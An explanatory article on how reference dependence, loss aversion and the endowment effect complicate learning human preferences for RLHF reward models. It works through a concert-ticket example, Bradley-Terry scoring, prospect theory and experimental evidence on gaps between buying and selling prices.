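# Reference dependence and endowment effects as obstacles to learning human preferences

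## What a reward model assumes about human preferences

Reference dependence is the tendency to value an outcome partly by how it compares with a starting level, such as what one already owns or expected to get. The best-known example is the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Both effects matter for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems on human choices and ratings, and the usual training method assumes those answers reflect one stable set of values.

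Suppose an assistant manages its user's email and calendar, and must decide whether to accept a $60 offer for a concert ticket the user owns. If it asks whether the user would give up the ticket for $60, the user says no. If it asks whether the user would rather have the ticket or $60 in cash, the user chooses the cash. The possible outcomes are the same in both cases: the user has the ticket, or has $60 more and no ticket. The lowest sum the user would choose over the ticket also depends on the question. The user is answering honestly and carefully, and would probably give the same answers if asked again. An assistant that had learned its user's preferences should know whether to sell, but it is not obvious what preference there is to learn from these answers.

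### From preferences to rewards

Someone prefers A to B when they rank A higher, for whatever reason. Utility is a number assigned to each option so that the preferred option always has the larger number. Such numbers exist only when preferences meet certain conditions. The main one, as Tversky and Kahneman explain in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Each option then has a value that does not depend on what else is on offer. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the idea to gambles, proving that a person whose preferences meet a few such conditions chooses as if maximising the average utility of the possible outcomes.

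The idea of reward has a different origin, which Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* traces from experiments on animal learning to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more of a numerical signal. In a game or a control problem, the designer can write the reward down, and the same action in the same state always earns the same number. Nobody can write down a formula for good advice or a kind tone, so developers estimate one from people's preferences. Lambert objects in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that this treats preferences and rewards as interchangeable when they are different kinds of thing, and that essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold for the people who supply the data. That is probably too harsh for easy comparisons, where one answer is plainly better than the other,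 but it seems about right for the ticket.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers take a language model that only continues text and train it to answer requests. Second, they collect comparisons from annotators, people paid to judge AI outputs, who see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score. Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model's scores replace annotators' judgments in this step, so no human needs to look at the new responses.

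The link between marks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The predicted probability that a person prefers A is one half when the two scores are equal, and it rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them.

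Suppose that 73% of users keep their tickets when asked whether to sell them. The formula then gives the ticket a fitted score 1 point above the cash, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. Suppose also that only 27% choose the ticket when offered either a ticket or cash. Fitted to those answers, the ticket scores 1 point below the cash. If the developers pool equal numbers of answers to the two questions without recording which question each user saw, the ticket wins half the time and the gap is zero, which fits neither group of answers. If 60% of the pooled answers are to the question about selling, the ticket scores 0.19 points above the cash.

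The third step of RLHF can enlarge even a gap as small as 0.19. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution: ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly the developers push for high scores. With β at 10, a gap of 0.19 makes the odds of keeping over selling more than six times what they were, so a slight imbalance in the wording of the questions becomes a fairly firm policy of favouring keeping tickets.

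Halpern and colleagues also describe a theorem about how Bradley-Terry training handles disagreement. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, it ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They are concerned with disagreement between people, but the same arithmetic applies when one person's answers to two questions conflict. The ranking then weights each question by how often the developers happened to ask it.

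RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook, in its version of September 2026, places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of a good answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the solution to a mathematics or coding problem. Instruction tuning now mostly uses text written by AI models instead of humans. Academic work finds that preference labels from AI models perform comparably to human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In his lecture, Lambert puts a typical contract for such data at about $500,000 and shows ChatGPT asking users to pick between two answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, name safety training, personalisation and evaluation as areas where preference data remains central.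 It is central to the ticket case too, because no program can check whether selling was right. Using an AI grader doesn't avoid the difficulty if its developers judge it by its agreement with human ratings.

### Three invariances

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) lists the assumptions that the Bradley-Terry formula makes about annotators. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility with some personal bias and picks the response that seems higher. The difference between an annotator's biases about the two responses is an independent random draw from a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. The formula therefore allows for bias that pushes different people in different directions and cancels out, but a question about giving something up pushes most people in the same direction.

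*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley-Terry more modestly, as a local approximation. On this reading, the score stands for whatever the annotators relied on in the sampled cases, with no claim that human values are literally a single number. This is reasonable, but the assistant needs to know what people want when nobody has asked them, and a score that sums up what they relied on when answering one kind of question may be a poor guide to that.

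The score carries over only if people's answers stay the same under three kinds of change. Rational choice theorists have a name for each.

Description invariance means that the answer does not depend on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman require two descriptions to lead to the same choice if the person would, on reflection, regard them as the same problem, even when the person has not reflected. They add that the principle is so basic that theorists tend to assume it tacitly instead of stating it as a testable axiom. The user who refuses to give up the ticket for $60, and then picks $60 over the ticket, violates description invariance.

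Procedure invariance means that the preference people express does not depend on the method of asking. In the standard case, described by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2006) in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, someone who prefers A to B should also set a higher minimum selling price on A, but people often set a higher price on B. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in which gamblers chose between a bet with a high chance of a modest win and one with a low chance of a large win. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the riskier one.

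In a later experiment that Slovic reports, only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences, which no utility scale could describe. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing. Data gathered by a single method can therefore look orderly. A reward model fitted to choices alone may predict further choices very well, leaving its developers with no hint that pricing would have produced a different ranking. Lambert lists several ways of collecting preferences, including side-by-side comparisons, thumbs up or down, scores out of five and picking one image from several, but nearly everyone trains on the comparisons and keeps the scores as a supplement.

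Reference independence means that a person's answer does not depend on their starting point. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, report that it often fails and that changing the reference point can reverse a preference. Reference independence differs from description invariance, though the two are easily confused because the wording of a question can suggest a starting point. Ownership changes the actual starting point, so an owner and a non-owner who read the same sentence about a ticket and $60 may answer differently. To find out which invariance has failed, an experimenter has to vary one thing at a time: the phrasing for the same owner, then the method (naming a price or making a choice), then ownership itself.

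A reward model could still represent reference dependence, because its score normally depends on the prompt as well as the response. A developer could record in the prompt whether the user already owns the ticket, or which question the user answered, so that the score varies with it. The assistant would then have two scores for selling the same ticket at the same price, and would still need a reason to act on one rather than the other.

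### Four meanings of "unstable"

When people say that preferences are unstable they may mean any of four things, and each does different damage.

Conflicting answers may come from random error. The user might have meant to tap "keep" and tapped "sell", or been half asleep. Such answers scatter around a settled value, and the Bradley-Terry model is designed to handle them because its logistic curve describes that scatter. With enough labels, the errors average out. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard approach treats almost all disagreement this way, with conflicting labels as noisy observations of a shared truth.

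A frame is any feature of how a choice is presented that leaves the final outcomes unchanged. Its effects are, in Tversky and Kahneman's words, "too systematic to be dismissed as random error", and they violate one or more of the three invariances. More data does not help, because asking a thousand questions about giving up tickets only gives a more precise estimate of how people answer that kind of question. Ghafouri and colleagues offer a partial defence of training on such answers. They grant that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a developer can measure and may defensibly use if the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. They do not extend this defence to variation that follows surface wording or the order of presentation. Ownership is hard to place in either category, because it is a fact about the user's life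 but leaves the final outcomes unchanged.

A person can also change their mind. The user would sell the ticket on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, after a friend buys the next seat. Both answers were right when given, so the assumption of a fixed utility is wrong, and the assistant should go by Wednesday's answer instead of averaging the two. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning theory assumes fixed rewards while human preferences drift, and that judging many examples in a row may shift an annotator's preferences, although training treats the judgments as independent.

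Finally, the user may have no preference to report. A user who has never heard of the band may still answer, out of politeness or because the screen won't close without an answer. Survey researchers call such replies non-attitudes. They violate the first assumption, that each option has a utility for this person, and the form's design can hide them. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models that had no midpoint, so every annotator had to lean one way. Adding a tie option only partly solves this problem, because a score gap of zero may come from a user who has thought about it and is indifferent, from one who has no view, or from two strong and opposite answers to two different questions.

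A constructed preference is one that a person puts together while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. It falls between a preference that depends on the frame and no preference at all. Slovic quotes a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. RLHF assumes, like the first umpire, that values exist beforehand, as body temperature does, and that people report them with some error. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire's view. If the preference about the ticket is constructed in this way, the assistant helps produce it by asking, and then records it.

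Developers can partly tell these cases apart by asking again. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating identical items over time, rewording items without changing their meaning, and shuffling the order. In two datasets of human ratings, they find that annotators contradict themselves often, and in a consistent direction. They accept that a developer could instead fit a richer statistical model, with separate parameters for each annotator and each item, to absorb any pattern in the contradictions. But they argue that an extra noise term cannot separate responses with no information about values from responses that are informative only while the frame stays fixed, and that the two need different handling. A developer can discard the first kind, but discarding the second would lose both of the ticket owner's answers, each of which is a considered reply to the assistant's question.

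## Reference points and loss aversion

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers one explanation for both of the ticket owner's answers. The theory holds that people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than as final states such as having a ticket or having $60 more, and that a loss weighs more with them than an equal gain. Asking whether the user would give up the ticket presents it as a loss, while asking whether the user would rather have the ticket or the money presents it as a gain. Someone who answers both questions carefully can therefore put two different values on the same ticket.

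### The value function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, split a decision into two phases. People first frame the problem, which includes settling what counts as a gain or a loss, and then value the framed options. The theory gives a formula only for the second phase. Tversky and Kahneman concede that no formal theory of framing is available, though they think psychologists know a fair amount about its rules. The theory can therefore predict choices only after someone has supplied the reference point.

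If x is the change from the reference point, its value is

v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss (x < 0).

The exponents α and β are normally below 1, which produces diminishing sensitivity. Going from $100 to $200 matters less than going from nothing to $100, for losses as well as gains. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. Losses and gains of equal size cancel out when λ = 1, but when λ is above 1 the curve has a kink at the reference point and is steeper for losses.

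The most widely used values come from the 1992 paper. As Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) recount in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 25 graduate students from elite universities on the American west coast, in three sessions of lottery choices with no real money at stake. The median λ was 2.25 and the median exponent 0.88. With those numbers a gain of $100 has a value of about 58, a gain of $200 about 106, and a loss of $100 about −129. A coin toss that risks $100 would have to offer a prize of roughly $250 before the typical student took it. (Prospect theory also says that people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones, but nothing in the ticket case is left to chance.)

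Later estimates of the curvature are rather different. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers and found an average curvature for gains equivalent to an exponent of about 0.67. They also found that the best predictor of a study's estimates was how the experimenters elicited preferences. For instance, lists of choices gave flatter curves than single choices between two options. Imai and colleagues note that other differences between the studies may explain part of this, but it looks like a failure of procedure invariance in measuring prospect theory's own parameters.

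### Three prices for one ticket

The original theory dealt with gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended it to choices without risk, assuming that losses and disadvantages affect preferences more than gains and advantages do. In the version in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023), a person values the change in each good separately, multiplies any loss by λ, and adds the results.

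Suppose the user's λ is 2, the ticket is worth $40 to them as a pure gain, and each dollar counts the same as the last. We can then work out three prices.

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the lowest price at which an owner would sell. An owner who sells for p dollars gains p and loses the ticket, so the sale is worth p − 2 × 40, which is zero when p is $80.

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the highest price a non-owner would pay. A buyer gains the ticket and loses p dollars, so the purchase is worth 40 − 2p, which reaches zero at p = $20.

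The choice price is the amount of money that a non-owner finds as good as receiving the ticket free. Both options are gains, so λ does not affect the price, which is $40.

These prices reproduce the user's behaviour. A user who owns the ticket refuses $60 because it is below $80, but the same user, given a free choice between the ticket and $60, takes the cash because it is above $40. Loss aversion raises the seller's price and lowers the buyer's, each by a factor of λ, so the ratio of WTA to WTP is λ squared, or 4. Curvature changes the figures only a little. With an exponent of 0.88 for money and the choice price still at $40, WTA would be about $88 and WTP about $18.

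The $20 figure depends on treating the money a buyer hands over as a loss, which is questionable. Tversky and Kahneman remark in the 1992 paper that they would expect a person to be indifferent between receiving a $10 bill and receiving a $20 bill then giving back $10 in change, which would mean that the change is not felt as a loss. A user who has put money aside for concerts may not feel the price of a ticket as a loss either. If so, buying has a value of 40 − p and WTP rises to $40, the same as the choice price. The owner still asks $80, so the gap shrinks from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2 with no change in λ.

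### Where the reference point lies

The simplest account places the reference point at the status quo, meaning whatever the person has now. This works for an owner who bought a ticket last month and has hardly thought about it since. It works less well for an owner who listed the ticket for sale a week ago and has already planned what to do with the money. That owner still has the ticket but probably would not feel the sale as a loss.

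In 2006 the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* that the reference point is what a person expected to happen. Their formula, in the form that Chapman and colleagues give, is

U(x | r) = u(x) + η(u(x) − u(r)) if u(x) ≥ u(r)

U(x | r) = u(x) + ηλ(u(x) − u(r)) if u(x) < u(r).

u(x) and u(r) are the ordinary utilities of the outcome x and the expected outcome r, and η sets how much gains and losses count relative to ordinary utility. At η = 0, the reference point has no effect and the formula describes the conventional economic agent. With several goods, the total is the sum of the formula's values for each good. If the person was unsure what to expect, the model compares every possible outcome with every outcome they thought possible and weights each comparison by the probabilities.

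λ has a weaker effect in this model because ordinary utility also counts. Losing the ticket reduces total utility by the ticket's ordinary utility times 1 + ηλ, and gaining it adds that utility times 1 + η. With η = 1 and λ = 3, these factors are 4 and 2, so a loss weighs twice as much as a gain overall. If the ticket's ordinary utility equals that of $40, the prices are the same as before. An owner who expects to keep the ticket asks $80, and a non-owner who expects to buy nothing offers $20.

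The two accounts make different predictions when the owner expects to sell. If the owner has been counting on the $60, keeping the ticket would mean gaining a ticket and losing $60. Since 2 × 40 is less than 4 × 60, the owner sells. An owner who expects to sell at a given price will do so as long as that price is above $20. At any price between $20 and $80, then, owners do what they expected to do, so two owners with the same tastes, the same λ and the same ticket can make different choices.

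A goal is a third possible reference point. A user who paid $90 for the ticket and is determined to recover that money may count a $60 sale as $30 short, whatever price the market led them to expect. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) lists performance in athletic contests among the behaviours that economists have explained by loss aversion. A runner who wants to finish in under four hours does not own that time and may not expect to achieve it, but can still experience four hours and one minute as a failure.

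A person's reference points of what they have, what they expect and what they aim for often coincide, since people mostly expect to keep what they have and aim for something near what they expect. An assistant that manages a calendar and an inbox will tend to be used when these reference points differ, because plans are changing and the user is about to buy, sell or cancel something.

### Why behaviour does not reveal λ by itself

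If an observer has seen the user sell tickets like this one at $80 and buy them at $20, the observer's estimates of λ and of the ticket's value as a pure gain depend on what the observer assumes about reference points.

| Assumption | λ | Value as a pure gain | WTA | Choice price | WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, with money spent felt as a loss | 2 | $40 | $80 | $40 | $20 |
| Status quo, with money spent not felt as a loss | 4 | $20 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
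| Expectations, with η = 1 | 3 | $40 | $80 | $40 | $20 |

All three rows fit the observed prices exactly. Asking for a choice price would distinguish the second row from the others, but the first and third give the same three prices with different values of λ. An observer who has only the selling price can rule out even less, because a $40 ticket with λ = 2, an $80 ticket with no loss aversion and a $20 ticket with λ = 4 would all produce it.

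Gambles seem to test loss aversion more cleanly, since the stakes are only money, but they have to be mixed, with one outcome on each side of the reference point. In a choice between losing $50 for certain and a coin toss that costs $100 or nothing, the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels out. The observer therefore needs to know the reference point to choose a gamble that reveals λ.

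An experimenter might hand someone $15 and then offer a coin toss that wins $20 or loses $10. If the person already regards the $15 as their own, accepting implies a λ below 2 (ignoring curvature). If they still regard it as the experimenter's money, the choice is between a certain $15 and a toss that pays $35 or $5. Every outcome is then a gain, so accepting gives no information about λ.

Researchers usually deal with this by assuming a reference point. Of the estimates that Brown and colleagues collected, about three quarters put it at zero, 11.5% at the status quo and 3.4% at expectations. Models with the same λ can also make quite different predictions. For a lottery ticket with an even chance of a prize, the formulas in Chapman and colleagues imply that a λ of 2 makes the selling price 4 times the buying price if people treat the lottery like any other good. The ratio is 1.5 in Kőszegi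 and Rabin's model with η = 1, and 2 in a later version of prospect theory that accounts for how the two lotteries' outcomes are correlated. Inferring λ from an observed ratio would therefore give a different value under each model.

### How large loss aversion is

Under those assumptions, the average λ is fairly well established. Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The journal version of their analysis, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), gives a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The λ of 2 in the ticket case is therefore a reasonable round figure for the average. Few features of the studies' designs were strongly related to the estimates.

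The mean estimate of loss aversion is a poorer guide to any one person. The narrow interval describes uncertainty about the mean, while the middle half of the raw estimates ran from 1.34 to about 2.4 and the full range was 0.04 to over 23. A minority of very loss-averse people also pull averages up. In the 85 cases where researchers reported both a mean and a median for the same group, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

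The mean also reflects money more than goods like tickets, since money was the reward in 83% of the studies. Brown and colleagues had meant to include research that compares buying and selling prices, but they left most of it out because it was not designed to estimate λ, and extracting one would have required assumptions that its authors had not made. Researchers disagree about whether a λ estimated from gambles applies to goods.

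Two smaller meta-analyses that Brown and colleagues describe found less loss aversion. One covered 109 estimates from consumers' brand choices and got 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between the studies. The other fitted a single model to the original data from 17 articles on mixed gambles and got 1.31. That result deserves some weight because using a single model removes the freedom researchers otherwise have to choose their assumptions.

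The larger challenge is that about half the studies in the 607-estimate collection used university populations. Chapman and colleagues ran three surveys of representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, with real payments, and found that 57%, 47% and 55% were loss tolerant, meaning that λ was below 1 and gains outweighed equal losses. Among students who took very similar surveys, the proportions were 32%, 22% and 16%.

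The difference is clear from one question, in which participants could take nothing or toss a coin to win $10 or lose $12. The toss loses a dollar on average, and accepting it implies a λ below 0.83 if the person is otherwise neutral about risk. In the representative sample, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of the students. Chapman and colleagues had asked 87 experts to predict both figures. Their prediction for the students was nearly right, at 31%, but their average guess for the general population was 30%.

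A general taste for gambling doesn't explain this. When no loss was possible, only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, although the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. Inattention doesn't seem to explain it either, and a model in which people treated their stake as the researchers' money fitted the choices very badly. The procedure for estimating each person's λ also started by assuming strong loss aversion, with an average λ of 2.3, so low estimates came from people's answers despite that assumption.

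Earlier studies may have missed loss tolerance because of the questions they used. Chapman and colleagues point to a survey of the general population that offered 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average. If the reference point is zero, answers to such questions cannot reveal strong loss tolerance. The survey reported a median λ of 2.38, but this figure ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 depending on statistical assumptions.

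For an assistant with many users, the spread of λ matters more than its mean. If λ measured in gambles also applied to tickets, a user with a λ of 0.8 and the same $40 ticket would sell it for as little as $32 and pay up to $50 to get it. An assistant that assumed a λ of 2 for everyone would correct this user's answers in the wrong direction. People with less education and lower measured cognitive ability were more often loss tolerant, so these errors would be more common among them.

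### Loss aversion without losses

All these estimates rest on the assumption that people turn down mixed gambles because they dislike the possible loss. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether they might just find the gambles hard to evaluate. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes containing sums of money. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes for certain. For example, if 90 boxes contain $25 and ten are empty, the lottery gives a 90% chance of $25 and its mirror pays exactly $22.50.

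To measure loss aversion, Oprea fixed a loss of $10 or $15 in half the boxes and raised the gain in the other half until participants preferred the boxes to receiving nothing. In the lotteries they behaved as if λ was between about 1.5 and 2. They should have shown no loss aversion in the mirrors. A mirror with $14 in half the boxes and a $10 loss in the rest pays $2 for certain, but a person who acts as if λ were 1.5 turns it down and gets nothing. Loss aversion in the mirrors was about 80% as strong as in the lotteries, and people who departed further from the average payoff in one tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much of what prospect theory describes consists of mistakes people make when something is hard to value.

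Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) objected in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* that 75% of Oprea's participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors at the amount the mirrors paid out and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn added that 21% of the participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers also tend towards the middle of a price list, which alone makes long shots look overvalued and near-certainties undervalued, for both lotteries and mirrors.

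Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the reversal came from the critics' use of medians. Among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors still departed from the true payoff in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained strong. Oprea also argued that the questions were meant to train people, and that error rates fell sharply as they worked through them. Both sides' figures can be correct. If most careful participants value a mirror exactly and a minority get it wrong, nearly always in the same direction, the median valuation error is zero even though the mean error isn't.

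The economist Peter Wakker accepted Oprea's basic finding but rejected many readers' conclusion that it counts against prospect theory. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, which apply to brightness and temperature as much as to money, and never claimed the patterns were rational. Finding the same patterns without risk therefore supports the theory as a description of behaviour. Replying to the blog, Oprea also denies that the original paper rejected prospect theory, so the remaining dispute is about why people behave as the theory describes.

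The most extensive evidence on that comes from *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, in which Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people. They made the absence of risk more obvious in the riskless tasks and checked separately whether each participant had understood each task. Two of the patterns they studied were classic departures from standard theory, a reluctance to take small gambles and a shift in preferences when all the chances of winning shrink in proportion. Once they removed confused answers, both patterns stayed strong in the risky tasks but became much weaker in the riskless ones, which counts against complexity as the main explanation for them.

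Bernheim and colleagues did not test loss aversion itself. The best available figure for it comes from Oprea's follow-up with university students, who had more training and five times the usual stakes. Their loss aversion was 54% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Some of these students may also have mistaken mirrors for lotteries, in which case difficulty with the task probably accounts for less than 54% of measured loss aversion.

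## The gap between buying and selling prices

Loss aversion predicts a gap between selling and buying prices, and surveys had found one by the 1970s. *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) cites a survey in which hunters said they would pay $247 on average to save a duck habitat but would want $1,044 to accept its destruction. No money changed hands, so the hunters may have been bargaining or protesting. Researchers therefore turned to experiments with real goods and real cash, but still disagree about what those experiments measured.

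### Mugs, pens and chocolate

Knetsch gave coffee mugs to 76 students at the University of Victoria and, after a short questionnaire, offered to swap each mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. Students only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper to accept, but 89% kept the mug. In another class, 87 students began with the chocolate, and only 10% swapped it for a mug. A third group of 55 students began with neither, and 56% chose the mug. The classes were similar, so differences in taste can hardly explain a range from 10% to 89%. A Bradley-Terry model would score the mug 2.1 points above the chocolate if fitted to the students who began with mugs, and 2.2 points below it if fitted to those who began with chocolate.

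Knetsch then repeated the test with money. He gave 41 students two chocolate bars and asked for the smallest sum they would take for them, and gave 39 others two dollar bills and asked for the smallest number of bars they would take instead. Both groups stated the least they would accept for giving something up, so nobody had to make an offer as a buyer. The students who began with chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83, and those who began with money valued it at about $0.90.

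Some economists expected the effect to disappear in a market, where people see prices and can learn from experience. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) tested this with 44 students at Cornell University. The students began by trading tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a value written on each student's form. Half the students owned a token, everyone marked the prices at which they would trade, and the experimenters worked out the price at which supply met demand. Standard theory predicted 11 trades in each round, and the students made 12, 11 and 10.

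The experimenters then gave a $6 university mug to every second student and ran four more markets under the same rules, one of which, drawn at random afterwards, would count. Since chance decided who had a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have started with people who liked them less than the typical student did, and those people should have sold to keener students who had none. The predicted number of trades was again 11. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reports 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades in the four markets. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. Pens traded slightly more often, four or five times a round, and trading showed no upward trend for either good. Over four experiments of this kind, trade in tokens reached 91% of the predicted volume and trade in goods only 31%.

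The token markets make several simple explanations unlikely. Students who found the forms confusing, or who overstated their selling prices from a habit of haggling, should also have traded too few tokens. In another experiment a random draw set the price, so no student could influence it, but the median seller still asked $5.75 while the median buyer offered $2.25. Face-to-face bargaining didn't close the gap either. Of 35 pairs of students, 29 agreed on a price for a ticket that was worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the other student. One student in each pair had also won a chocolate bar in a game and could sell it to the other, but only seven bars changed hands, although standard theory predicted 17 or 18.

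Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler also separated reluctance to sell from reluctance to pay. They added a group of choosers, who owned no mug and said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers face the same outcomes, because both go home with either a mug or the money. At Simon Fraser University the median prices were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. At the University of British Columbia they were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00. Owning the mug at least doubled its price at both universities, as in the ticket case. Reluctance to pay was less consistent, since buyers at Simon Fraser hardly seem to have felt the money they spent as a loss, but at British Columbia the median price for choosers was 75% above that for buyers.

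Owning a thing does not necessarily make people like it more. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half of a class of 63 students received a pen. All the students rated the attractiveness of six possible gifts, then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of those who already had a pen, 56% chose the pen, compared with 24% of the rest, yet the owners had not rated pens as more attractive. This fits the idea that ownership makes a thing more painful to give up but no more appealing. A developer who collected only ratings could therefore miss an endowment effect that is clear in the same people's choices.

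### The size of the gap across studies

Researchers have since measured the gap for movie tickets, hunting licences, nuclear waste sites and sandwiches contaminated with bacteria. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) analysed 201 experiments from 45 studies. On average, willingness to accept (WTA) was 7.17 times willingness to pay (WTP), but the median ratio was only 2.60, because a few very large ratios raised the mean. Even after Horowitz and McConnell dropped a ratio of 2,858 from the opening round of a salmonella experiment, the largest was 113.

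Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, reduced the influence of extreme ratios by averaging logarithms, which gives a geometric mean. For ratios of 2, 2 and 50, the ordinary mean is 18 and the geometric mean is about 6. Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*, report that Tunçel and Hammitt's overall figure was 3.28, with 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety. Both meta-analyses find smaller gaps for ordinary private goods, such as concert tickets. Horowitz and McConnell found that the ratio fell steadily as goods became more like money. Lotteries had lower ratios than ordinary goods, and tokens redeemable for cash had essentially no gap.

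The two meta-analyses also agree that hypothetical questions alone do not explain the gap, and that students show a smaller gap than other people. They disagree about incentive-compatible methods, which make an honest answer the most profitable one. Horowitz and McConnell found higher ratios with these methods, while Tunçel and Hammitt found significantly lower ones. The later analysis probably deserves more weight because it covers about twelve more years of experiments. It also found smaller gaps among people with experience valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials. It found smaller gaps in more recent studies too, and changes in the studies' methods explain only part of that decline.

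The ratio of selling to buying prices can also depend on how it is calculated. Rotteveel and colleagues obtained the original data from six healthcare studies and calculated a ratio of 1.86. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, their main analysis left out everyone who gave a price of zero, including the one in eight participants who would pay nothing for the service. They found that how they handled zeros considerably affected the ratio. They also collected nine published ratios based on medians, and at least five showed no gap.

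### Whether the gap is an artefact

Most careful experiments use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The owner states a minimum price, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the item sells at the drawn price if that is at least the stated minimum. The owner's statement affects whether the item sells but not the price, so the owner does best by stating their true minimum. An owner who values a ticket at $40 but asks for $60 gains nothing by overstating if the draw is $70, and misses a profitable sale if it is $50. People used to haggling may not see this. Sellers may then ask for too much and buyers offer too little, producing a gap even when both groups have the same preferences.

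In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler tried to remove every misunderstanding of this kind that had worried earlier researchers. They kept answers anonymous, used a modified version of the random-price procedure, trained participants in it extensively, and gave them paid practice. The gap for mugs disappeared. They concluded that earlier gaps were poor evidence for loss aversion. The same students' success in the token markets does not rule out misunderstanding, because a token's value was written on the form and a student could do well by copying that number without understanding why it was the best answer.

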